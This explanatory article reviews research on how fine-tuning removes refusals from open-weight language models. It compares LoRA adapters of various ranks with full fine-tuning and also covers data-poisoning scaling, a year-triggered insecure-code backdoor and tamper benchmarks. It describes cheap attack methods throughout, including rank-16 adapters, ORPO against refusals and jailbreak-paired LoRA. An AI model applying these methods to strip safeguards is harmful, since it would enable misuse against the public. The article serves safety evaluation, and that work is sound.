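# LoRA Rank and Full Fine-Tuning in the Loss of Safety Training

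## Safety training, refusals, and two ways to fine-tune a model

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text (pretraining). They then adjust the weights in post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud.

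Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can fit a model to a company's customer service, but it can also undo safety training. The two main methods are full fine-tuning, which may change every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's size depends on a number called its rank. Since 2023, researchers have shown that even a small adapter can remove most of a model's refusals. This raises the practical question of how small the adapter can be and which parts of the model it must be applied to. It also raises the theoretical question of whether refusal depends on only a few of the many directions in which the weights could change.

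### What safety training adds

Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, is a good example because Meta described its safety training at length and later experiments targeted it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. First, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe answers, and Meta trained the model to imitate the safe answers. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the team switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared several answers to the same prompt and picked the safest, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their picks, and training pushed the chat model toward answers that the reward model scored highly. The last step was context distillation. The model answered prompts preceded by an instruction to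 be safe and responsible, and Meta then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

Safety training is a late and fairly light adjustment. Pretraining ran over 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's test of how the amount of safety data affects the model used up to about 100,000 safety samples, alongside about 900,000 for helpfulness. Meta also chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data, partly because models pretrained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. So safety training mostly changes what the model does with what it has already learned. In Meta's example, a prompt asks for a scam email requesting $10,000. The version without safety RLHF wrote the email, and the later version declined.

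Meta's guidelines asked for a response that deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks and then adds further information where possible. A good answer to a harmful request may therefore contain no refusal phrase, which complicates measurement.

### Who can fine-tune the safety away

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Two groups of people can do it.

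The first group has the model's weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and train them with whatever method, rank and layers they choose. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used a quantized form of LoRA to reduce the largest Llama 2-Chat model's refusals to about 1% of harmful test requests. They point out that Meta's paper describes safety training and adversarial testing in detail but does not discuss this threat, and that a developer cannot recall weights after release.

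The second group consists of customers of a fine-tuning service. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the customer uploads training examples and gets access to a modified model. The customer controls little besides the data, and the provider can inspect that data and test the resulting model. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Xiangyu Qi and others used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to break the safety training with a tiny dataset. Qi's group also found that training on harmless data could weaken it by accident.

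Open-weight models are much better for studying rank because experimenters can set the rank themselves and compare the weight matrices before and after training. Customers of a fine-tuning service usually can't do either, so results from these services show that training data alone can damage safety training, but reveal little about how much the weights changed.

### Refusal rate and unsafety score

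Studies in this area often report a refusal rate and an unsafety score. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. The unsafety score is the share of responses to harmful test requests that a judge (a person or another model) labels unsafe. The two do not add up to 100% because some responses are neither refusals nor unsafe, such as a warning with some general advice, or gibberish.

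The simplest way to count refusals is phrase matching, which searches each response for stock wording such as "I cannot fulfill your request". It misses refusals in unusual words, and it can wrongly count a response that opens with an apology and then complies. Lermen and colleagues used phrase matching on their two sets of test requests. For one set, a human also read all 886 responses from the 70B model. They added the refusals that phrase matching had missed and reported the higher count. Doing so weakened their own claim that refusals had nearly vanished, which makes their low refusal figure more credible.

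Model judges evaluate the whole response but differ in what they measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four test sets. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labels content safe or unsafe, and the share it labels unsafe is the harmfulness rate. The evaluator that comes with the SORRY-Bench test set classifies each response as compliance or refusal. After fine-tuning on harmless instruction data, compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, as expected if some answers are safe without being refusals. For the smallest model, with about 1 billion weights, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling and compliance rising over five passes through the training data.

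The results also depend on the choice of test requests. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics, it was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on another of their sets, which contained prompts classified as unambiguously harmful in intent.

Researchers usually check automatic methods against human ratings, which have problems too. Touvron and colleagues call human evaluation of generated text subjective and noisy, and warn that their safety ratings depend on the prompt set, the guidelines and the individual raters. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 and human raters largely agreed in ranking chatbots by quality but sometimes disagreed strongly, and that GPT-4's verdict shifted with the order of the two answers it was comparing. They compared the general quality of chat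 answers, so their findings are only indirect evidence about safety judgments.

These numbers mean little without a test of what the model can still do. If fine-tuning damages a model so badly that it replies to every request with the letter C, phrase matching will give a refusal rate of zero, and the damage will look like a complete removal of safety training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues encountered almost exactly this case when they fine-tuned models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then gave one-letter answers to the safety prompts too, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these letters unsafe. The version of Qwen 3 4B that was most accurate on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 49%, compared with 27% for the original model. The researchers attribute such rises to a loss of ability that Llama Guard 3 misclassified as a loss of safety.

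The usual precaution is to test general knowledge and reasoning before and after fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. These tests rule out gross damage but may miss the one-letter failure, because a model that has learned to answer everything with a letter may do well on a multiple-choice exam (the Qwen model's accuracy on ARC itself had risen from 78% to 87%). Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a separate language model; a high value suggests incoherent output. The most informative experiments report at least how often each fine-tuned model refuses, how harmful its answers are, and whether it still writes sensible prose.

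### The arithmetic of a low-rank change

A weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns turns an input vector *x* of length *k* into an output vector *Wx* of length *d*. Full fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts all of *W*'s values in the direction that makes the training examples more probable. The result is *W* + Δ*W*, where the change Δ*W* has *d* × *k* free numbers, as many as *W* itself.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to restrict the change to a product of two thin matrices:

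$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Training updates *A* and *B* and leaves *W* frozen. The adapter's rank is *r*, and the experimenter sets the constant α. The scaling factor α/*r* acts much like a learning rate (the size of each training step), which complicates comparisons between ranks.

For an input *x*, the adapter computes *Ax*, a list of *r* numbers, and *B* expands that list into a vector as long as the output. The adapter scales this vector and adds it to *Wx*. At rank 1, *A* is one row, so *Ax* is one number, which measures how strongly the input points in one direction. *B* is one column, and the adapter adds that column to the output in proportion to the number. However long the training runs, a rank-1 adapter can respond to only one direction in the input of each matrix and can change the output along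 only one line. An adapter of rank *r* can use at most *r* input directions and *r* output directions per matrix. This cap makes LoRA useful for studying how many dimensions a behaviour needs.

Training begins with random values in *A* and zeros in *B*. The product is then zero, and the model starts out behaving exactly as its developer left it, refusals included. The first training step shows how the restriction works. Let *G* be the gradient for *W*, the matrix that records how the training error would change with each weight. A step of full fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the weights by −η*G*. In LoRA, the gradient for *A* is (α/*r*)*B*ᵀ*G*, which is zero at first because *B* is zero. The gradient for *B* is (α/*r*)*GA*ᵀ. After one step of plain gradient descent, the change in the weight matrix is therefore

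$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G\,A^{\top}A$$

This is the full fine-tuning step multiplied by *A*ᵀ*A*, a matrix of rank at most *r* that depends only on the random starting values. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the adapter as a gradient compressor, which squeezes the gradient through *r* channels and expands it again. From the second step on, *A* also receives a gradient, so the channels can turn toward directions that lower the training loss.

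Hu and colleagues note that LoRA can express roughly what full fine-tuning can if one attaches adapters to all the weight matrices, trains the bias terms too, and raises *r* to the full rank of the matrices. A rank-1 adapter and full fine-tuning are thus two ends of a scale. LoRA and full fine-tuning still update the weights differently during training, so a high-rank adapter won't necessarily end up with the same weights as full fine-tuning on the same data.

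After training, a developer can compute *W'* once and store it in place of *W*. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. The developer can also keep *A* and *B* in a separate adapter file, add them when loading the model, and share the modified model by sharing only the adapter.

### Other ways to train a few parameters

LoRA is one of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods, which change or add only a small set of numbers in a model. Four other PEFT methods come up in research on refusals.

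Quantized LoRA, or QLoRA, stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values, 256 at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides a block of weights by the largest absolute value in it, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If the largest weight in a block is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 becomes 25.4, which rounds to 25, and converting it back gives about 0.098. Dettmers and colleagues store the weights at 4 bits, with values spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to follow, and convert them back to 16 bits whenever the model computes with them. The adapters stay at 16 bits and receive all the updates. This avoids training the quantized weights themselves, which is where earlier quantization techniques failed.

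AdaLoRA varies the rank during training by masking the ranks that contribute least, so different matrices can end up with adapters of different rank.

IA3 trains vectors instead of matrices. The vectors multiply some of the model's activations entry by entry, so IA3 can amplify or dampen each entry but cannot mix entries.

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few vectors that go before the user's text, as if they were extra words. Hu and colleagues object that the added vectors in methods of this kind reduce the amount of text the model can process.

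### Counting the trainable parameters in Llama 2 7B

The smallest Llama 2 model, a stack of 32 blocks, shows how large these differences are. Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The attention part has four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, called query, key, value and output (*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2025). The MLP has three matrices, each connecting a width of 4,096 to a width of 11,008 (*Mini-Sequence Transformer*, 2024).

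In each block, the four attention matrices hold 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 67.1 million weights and the three MLP matrices hold 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 135.3 million, which makes 202.4 million per block and 6.48 billion in 32 blocks. Two more matrices, which convert between the 32,000 vocabulary entries and the model's width of 4,096, add 0.26 billion. The total is about 6.7 billion weights, and full fine-tuning may change all of them.

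An adapter of rank *r* on a matrix with *k* inputs and *d* outputs trains *r* × (*k* + *d*) numbers, since *A* holds *r* × *k* and *B* holds *d* × *r*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is 8,192 × *r*. The model has 32 blocks, so adapting only the query and value matrices means adapting 64 matrices, which trains 524,288 × *r* numbers. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same figure. Adapting all seven matrices in each block trains 4 × 8,192 × *r* = 32,768 × *r* numbers in the attention part and 3 × (4,096 + 11,008) × *r* = 45,312 × *r* in the MLP, for a total of 2,498,560 × *r* over the 32 blocks.

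| Rank | Query and value matrices | Share of all weights | All attention and MLP matrices | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 million | 0.008% | 2.50 million | 0.04% |
| 8 | 4.19 million | 0.06% | 19.99 million | 0.30% |
| 64 | 33.6 million | 0.50% | 159.9 million | 2.4% |

The counts are similar for newer models of about this size. The same count for Llama 3.1 8B, in *Turbo Connection* (2026), is 81,920 × *r* per block, compared with 78,080 × *r* here. IA3 usually trains three vectors per block, of lengths 4,096, 4,096 and 11,008, or about 0.61 million numbers in the whole model. Prompt tuning with 20 trainable vectors would train about 82,000 numbers.

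The number of trained parameters depends as much on which matrices get adapters (the target modules) as on the rank. Adapters on only the query and value matrices would need a rank of about 38 to train as many parameters as rank-8 adapters on all the linear layers. Hu and colleagues studied adapters only on the attention matrices. Dettmers and colleagues, training a 7B model on ordinary instruction data, matched full fine-tuning only when they put adapters on all the linear layers of every block. Readers therefore need to know an experiment's target modules as well as its rank.

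Rank and parameter count also measure different things. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 2,048 trains as many numbers as the matrix contains, but its update can span only half of the 4,096 dimensions. A rank-1 adapter with a parameter count equal to 0.008% of the model's weights still has half a million adjustable numbers and a separate direction of change in each of 64 matrices, so its change to the model as a whole is not limited to one dimension.

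### Memory for a 70-billion-weight model

Small groups can fine-tune large models because of this saving in memory. The weights of a 70B model occupy 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Lermen and colleagues put the practical requirement at 70 to 80 GB with 8-bit quantization and at 35 GB or more with 4-bit. The exact amount depends on the rank, the choice of weights and the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates.

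Full fine-tuning needs far more memory because the computer must store a gradient for every weight as well as the weight itself. The common optimizer Adam also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Dettmers and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning a 65B model at 16 bits requires more than 780 GB. That works out to 12 bytes per weight, which is consistent with two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient and four for each running average. At the same rate, a 70B model would need 840 GB. Freezing the weights removes about 700 GB of this, and quantizing them to 4 bits removes another 105 GB.

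*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that with LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and running averages. At 12 bytes each, the 20 million adapter parameters in the 7B example take 0.24 GB. Even a rank-64 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix would take about 1.9 GB. Dettmers and colleagues found that in a 7B model, the 4-bit weights took 5,048 MB and the adapter parameters 26 MB, so shrinking the adapter further saved very little memory. Someone who wants to strip a model of its refusals therefore has almost no financial reason to prefer rank 1 to rank 64.

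## Removing refusals with small adapters in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed almost all refusals from Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, which covered generating synthetic training examples and renting one GPU. They trained LoRA adapters on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions with the frozen weights stored at 8 bits. They did the same with 4-bit weights for Mixtral, a model that runs each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The 70B result matters most because that model was the most capable one with public weights when Meta released it, and Meta had put it through all three steps of safety training.

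### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

The first test was AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions that another research group wrote. The original Llama 2-Chat models refused almost all of them. The fine-tuned 70B model refused 5, or about 1%.

AdvBench is repetitive (24 of its 520 instructions are slight variations on one request about bombs) and has little on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second set, RefusalBench, by writing a few requests for each of seven kinds of misuse and having GPT-4 generate similar ones. Of the resulting 783 requests, the original 70B model refused 744 (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%), with no more than two in any category.

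After the fine-tuning, they added an eighth category of 103 requests about copyrighted material, a subject absent from the training examples. This raises the refusal rate to 1.9%, or about 17 refusals in 886 requests, of which around 12 must come from the copyright category. The model thus complied with almost nine in ten requests of a kind it had not been trained on, which suggests that the training weakened refusals in general. But many of the copyright requests are fairly benign, and the refusal count for the original 70B model covers only the other seven categories, so it's hard to know how far refusals fell in this one.

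A cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get past refusals without fine-tuning, so the original models were also tested with a simple prompt of this kind. They still refused 35 to 55% of the AdvBench instructions, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none.

### Weak points in the design

The RefusalBench count for the fine-tuned 70B model is the most trustworthy because it includes refusals that a human reader caught. The counts for the other models, and all the AdvBench counts, come from phrase matching alone, with one list of phrases for Llama and a longer one for Mixtral. If phrase matching missed any refusals by the original 70B model, its true refusal rate was above 95% and the drop after fine-tuning was even larger. If it missed any by the fine-tuned 7B and 13B models, their reported refusal rates are a little too low.

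A more serious worry is that the training examples may overlap with the test. The same people wrote both, and the training examples covered the seven original RefusalBench categories. If the test requests closely resemble the training requests, the 0.6% refusal rate is weaker evidence about harmful requests in general. Outsiders can't check how similar they are because the team withheld the dataset. AdvBench is better evidence because its requests came from elsewhere, and the refusal rate on it was also about 1%.

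The experiment also has no unsafety score, and nobody graded the answers for usefulness. The sample answers in the paper are fluent and on topic, but the researchers picked them. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, partly filled this gap with a 13B model that they say they trained without any parameter-efficient method. Human raters found that it seldom refused harmful requests and was on average moderately to very helpful with them. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, lists the same 13B model as a QLoRA run. He reports that the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 also came to comply with most harmful test requests and lost several points in grade-school mathematics. Because the two papers conflict on how the 13B model was trained, it can't be used to compare adapters with full fine-tuning.

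Lermen and colleagues found that the 70B model's MMLU score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 and its HellaSwag score from 0.82 to 0.83. These gains are probably noise, but serious damage is unlikely given these scores. Mixtral lost about 0.7 percentage points on each test, which they count as no effect. Multiple-choice tests like these would not reveal a decline in long calculations, programming or extended writing.

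The largest gap, for anyone interested in rank, is that the paper doesn't state the rank of the adapters, either in the main text or in the appendix. It also doesn't name the matrices that received them. The team kept the exact method to themselves so that others could not copy the attack, and the rank may have gone unreported for the same reason. Training on a single GPU rules out a very large adapter on a 70B model, but ranks of 4, 16 or 32 would all be compatible with what the paper reports. So the study shows that a quantized adapter is enough to remove nearly all refusals from a 70B model, but it doesn't show how small the adapter can be. (The same paper suggests that developers might one day guarantee a model's robustness against adapters up to a certain rank, and such a guarantee would need exactly this missing number.)

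### Does a larger model lose its refusals more easily?

The Llama 2 results don't show whether model size affects how easily refusals are removed. All three sizes, from 7B to 70B, ended up with hardly any refusals, so there was no difference left to measure. A fairer comparison would use so little harmful training data that the models lose only some of their refusals.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The models came from eight series, such as Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, each with several sizes. Every model was trained with QLoRA at rank 16 on 4-bit weights, using 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful and the rest were harmless passages from books. After each of five passes through the data, every model answered 50 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini scored the answers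 from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to those that did not refuse and were also specific and convincing. The researchers measured how much this score rose from its level before fine-tuning.

They then fitted a regression that can be written as

$$\text{rise in score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

where *N* is the number of weights in the model. The constant α differs between model series and γ between shares of harmful data, so β captures the effect of size among models of the same series trained on the same mixture. A positive β means that larger models picked up more harmful behaviour.

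The estimate of β was 0.037 after the first pass and 0.063 (standard error 0.020) after the fifth. If the regression uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model with ten times as many weights would gain about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.24). The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

It's also unclear whether this effect is specific to safety training. Bowen and colleagues note that larger models generally learn more from the same number of examples. In two further experiments, they tried to teach the models a political slant and a habit of writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, neither of which has much to do with refusing harmful requests. Larger models picked up the political slant faster too (β = 0.040, p = 0.022), and the code result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (β =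 0.024, p = 0.129). This looks more like faster learning in general than like weaker refusals in larger models. The researchers suggest testing this by checking whether size matters more for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

The judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a large model can score higher than a small model that complies equally often, just because it writes better. Refusal rates alone would separate compliance from answer quality, but the regression uses only the combined score.

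Still, the experiment gives some evidence that larger models don't need a proportionally higher rank to lose their refusals. A rank-16 adapter is 0.78% the size of a square matrix of width 4,096 but only 0.39% the size of one of width 8,192. If larger models needed a proportionally higher rank, one would expect them to change less at a fixed rank, but in most series they changed more. Bowen and colleagues didn't vary the rank, though, and 16 may have been more than enough at every size. They also left full fine-tuning to future work.

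Google's Gemma 2 series went against the trend, with its larger versions learning less harmful behaviour than its smallest. The researchers singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results, and picking the most extreme of eight series exaggerates how unusual it is, so they applied a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates toward the average. With this correction, the probability of a reversed trend after the fifth pass was still 96%. The reversal could come entirely from the 2B version, which was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the larger models may not be especially robust. Another possible explanation the researchers mention is distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

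*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) also contains an exception. After fine-tuning on a cybersecurity dataset, Llama 2 70B lost more safety in some categories than the 3.8B model Phi 3 Mini, but Llama 3.1 8B lost the most. The evidence is preliminary, and the tests covered weaknesses such as prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to hijack the model), not refusals. Together with the Gemma 2 results, it suggests that how a developer trained a model may matter as much as its size.

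### Beyond 72 billion weights

The largest adapter in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues was on a 72B model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) added runs at 32B and 70B, but there is less evidence above 72B. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and measured refusals with a known jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get around safety training) attached to each harmful request. GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests before the fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many weights GPT-4o has, and customers can't see how many of them the service changes.

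OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, is a better source. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished version as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually report how often the released version refuses, which doesn't show how a version modified by an attacker would behave.

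Wallace and colleagues first trained away the refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates on such requests fell to nearly 0%, while the model performed about as well as before on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

This experiment extends the basic finding to a model considerably larger than Llama 2-Chat 70B, but it isn't evidence about adapters, because the paper doesn't mention LoRA or give the number of trained parameters. The imagined attacker is also much richer than the one in the Llama 2 experiment, with strong reinforcement learning infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. That budget also covers attempts to make the model more capable, and the paper gives no separate cost for removing refusals. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a cheap low-rank adapter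 would do the same to a 120B model, although nothing in the results for smaller models suggests that it would fail.

The next step was to test what the model could do once it stopped refusing, and the results varied by subject. On long-form questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After anti-refusal training, along with additional biology training and web browsing, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to better abilities. The model still did worse than experts on questions about debugging laboratory protocols.

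The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks it was tested on, so there were no refusals to remove. Additional training on hacking competitions improved its results only within the margin of error. Most of the remaining failures were general, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Removing refusals helps an attacker only with tasks the model could already do but refused. Larger and more capable models can do more of the tasks they refuse, and this may matter more than any difference in how quickly they lose their refusals.

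OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss-120b didn't depend on its refusals surviving fine-tuning. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity even after adversarial fine-tuning. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the fine-tuned model's level.

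In the second comparison, Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same malicious fine-tuning, so those models' worst-case abilities are probably higher than their scores suggest. The researchers also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to the models already available, since a series of small steps could eventually make open-weight models dangerous without any single release standing out.

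## Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning compared

Testing whether an adapter removes refusals as thoroughly as full fine-tuning requires training the same model on the same harmful examples both ways, then giving both versions the same test questions. Neither the Llama 2-Chat experiment nor OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b made this comparison. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made it with four chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

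### Four models and the same 390 examples

The training data consisted of 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, with answers that comply. For the test, Zhang and colleagues took 1,900 questions from four public sets and removed any that closely resembled the training questions, which avoids the overlap that weakens the Llama 2 results. Three model judges voted on whether each response was unsafe. Their verdicts agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 responses. (The paper describes a majority vote in one place and elsewhere requires more than two of the three judges, which would mean all three. The rule was the same for every method, so the comparison survives either way.)

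All the low-rank adapters had rank 16 and trained less than 1% of the model's parameters. The table gives the unsafety score, in percent, before and after each kind of training. The last column is for ORPO, a different training objective, also applied through a rank-16 adapter.

| Model | Before | IA3 | AdaLoRA | QLoRA | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1 | 52.0 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
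| Mistral 7B | 53.1 | 56.0 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 24.8 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 63.9 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Average | 28.8 | 36.0 | 50.1 | 54.7 | 59.0 | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| Average without Gemma 2 | 37.7 | 47.3 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 74.1 |

On average, full fine-tuning left the models 12 points less safe than LoRA did. But about 88% of that gap comes from Gemma 2, and without it the gap shrinks to 2 points. On Llama 3.1, the two methods differ by 3 responses out of 1,900.

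GLM-4 is the only other model with a noticeable gap, 4.7 points or about 90 responses. The choice of test questions alone probably wouldn't produce a gap that large. But the table has only one score per model and method and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so it's hard to say whether a second pair of runs would show the same gap.

The adapter methods differ more from each other than LoRA differs from full fine-tuning. On GLM-4, AdaLoRA reached 49% and LoRA 75%. IA3 had little effect except on Llama 3.1, and raised the average by only 7 points. This may be because IA3 trains about as few parameters as a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices. It may also be because IA3's form is more restricted than LoRA's, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

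### Gemma 2 under a different objective

Ordinary LoRA training on 390 examples raised Gemma 2's unsafety score from 2% to 9%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 51%. ORPO raised it to 80% with an adapter of the same rank as LoRA's, 16. A change of rank 16 or less in each adapted matrix can therefore remove most of Gemma 2's refusals, so the rank was not what limited ordinary LoRA training.

Like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) raises the probability of the preferred answers in the training data. Each ORPO training example also contains a rejected answer, in this case a refusal. An answer with probability *P* has odds *P*/(1 − *P*), and ORPO adds a penalty that shrinks as the preferred answer's odds grow relative to the rejected answer's. The model therefore learns to comply and, separately, to stop refusing.

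Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this difference in Gemma 2 with the logit lens, which converts the state of each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. For one harmful question, the original model's last layers (27 to 42) yielded words such as "sorry" and "apologize". The pattern was much the same after LoRA training, but after ORPO, words belonging to a harmful answer appeared from layer 30 on. One question can only illustrate the difference, but the result is consistent with the scores.

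Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it lacks the part that imitates the preferred answer. It took Gemma 2 only to 23%, so the imitation part seems to matter too.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the number of trained parameters. That seems right for Gemma 2, although the ORPO runs also used a lower learning rate than the LoRA runs and trained on data that included refusals, so the objective was not the only difference. On the other three models, ORPO averages 74%, slightly below LoRA and full fine-tuning, which leaves little difference to explain.

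The same exception appeared with a second training set of 100 harmful examples. ORPO raised Gemma 2's score to 54%, and no other adapter method had much effect on it. That test did not include full fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues, who used rank-16 QLoRA, had likewise found that the larger Gemma 2 models picked up less harmful behaviour than the smallest one. Gemma 2 seems to resist ordinary adapter training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its safety data is the reason, but outsiders can't check this because Google hasn't published the data.

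### Were the learning rates matched?

The same learning rate changes the weights by different amounts in the two methods. With the Adam optimizer, each trained parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. Full fine-tuning trains the weights directly, so each weight moves by about that much. In LoRA, the first step changes only *B*, which is multiplied by the small random values in *A* before being added to the weight matrix, so each weight moves by much less than the learning rate.

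Researchers often give adapters a higher learning rate than they use for full fine-tuning. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) trained adapters at ten times the rate they used for full fine-tuning, because adapters start at zero and need larger steps to move away from it.

Zhang and colleagues list one learning rate for supervised training and a lower one for the preference-based methods, but give no separate rate for full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning ran at the supervised rate, its steps were much larger than LoRA's, and part of the Gemma 2 gap may come from that difference in step size. If it ran at another rate, we can't tell which method the comparison favours.

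The fully fine-tuned models also weren't tested for general ability. Zhang and colleagues ran four such tests on the adapter-trained models. LoRA lowered the average score from 74.7 to 68.5, while AdaLoRA, IA3 and ORPO each lowered it by about a point or less. After LoRA training, Llama 3.1 lost 19 points on a reading-comprehension test, and over a fifth of its answers no longer followed the required format. If LoRA did this much damage, full fine-tuning may have done more, and the unsafety score alone wouldn't show it.

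### Letting each method find its best settings

In TamperBench, a collection of attacks on safety training, Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each method. They tested 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had hardened against attack. For each model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of learning rate, training length, prompt format and, for adapters, a rank between 8 and 64. They measured each resulting model's harmfulness and its accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, then kept the most harmful of the 40 that lost no more than 10% of the original model's accuracy.

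The accuracy limit has a large effect on full fine-tuning. Without it, the search selected a fully fine-tuned Qwen3 8B whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model this inaccurate is of little use to an attacker, even if it complies with every request.

Averaged over the 21 models, the harmfulness score was 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA. The scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own grading scheme. As in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, a judge model scores each response from 0 to 1, whereas the unsafety scores in the table above are shares of responses. A refusal gets 0, and the score for any other response rises with the judge's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how specific and how convincing it is.

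For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the malicious attacks left a refusal rate of about 10% and average ratings of 4.82 and 4.75. These values give roughly 0.9 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2)/8 = 0.85, the average Hossain and colleagues report for the model.

A difference of 0.01 is negligible compared with the effect of changing the judge. When Hossain and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small model trained to imitate its grading, the average for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

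The most harmful attack in TamperBench trained a LoRA adapter on harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84 and scored highest of any attack on 14 of the 21 models, so the benchmark provides no evidence that adapters limit an attacker. All 21 models, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

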